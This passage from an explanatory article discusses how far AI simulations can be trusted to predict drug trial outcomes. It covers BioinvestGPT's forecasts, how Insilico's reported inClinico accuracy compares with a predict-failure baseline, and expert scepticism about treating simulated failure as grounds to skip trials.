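A simulation may be less useful for a molecule that has passed only a binding assay. All seven drugs had already been through earlier human trials, so the forecasts don't show that a simulation works at this stage. A simulation also relies on what scientists believe about a disease, so if they are wrong about the target, it may be wrong in the same way as the laboratory tests. BioinvestGPT's co-founder Bragi Lovetrue said of pelacarsen that "we got the mechanism wrong", because the model had not accounted for inherited differences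 in the size of the particle the drug lowers.

An older example shows why accuracy alone can mislead. In 2023 Insilico Medicine reported that its inClinico software had predicted Phase II trial outcomes with 79% accuracy (VentureBeat, *Insilico Medicine's generative AI tool inClinico's high accuracy in predicting clinical trial outcomes*). If those trials failed at BIO's rate for Phase II programmes, predicting failure every time would have been 71% accurate. The company also reported a more encouraging result on a different set of trials, for which the software would rate a successful trial above a failed one 88% of the time.

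Takeda's research chief, Andy Plump, told Reuters that he doesn't think AI is close to making definitive predictions. He has a reason to be sceptical, because BioinvestGPT predicts that Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib will fail in Phase II trials for two bowel diseases. Michael Levitt, who won a Nobel Prize for computer models of chemistry, told an audience in Shanghai that there are good models of atoms and proteins but not of patients, according to City News Service. He added that he wouldn't be surprised if Phase III became predictable within five years.

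Francisco Beca, chief medical officer of the simulation company QuantHealth, thinks by 2027 to 2029 it will probably be unethical to run a trial that a simulation predicts will fail. This would be reasonable if simulations had a long record of accurate predictions. But if companies stopped running those trials, nobody would find out how many of the rejected drugs would have worked, which is already the problem with candidates that fail in animals. Companies could avoid this problem by running some of the trials anyway, at least for drugs that patients can take safely.
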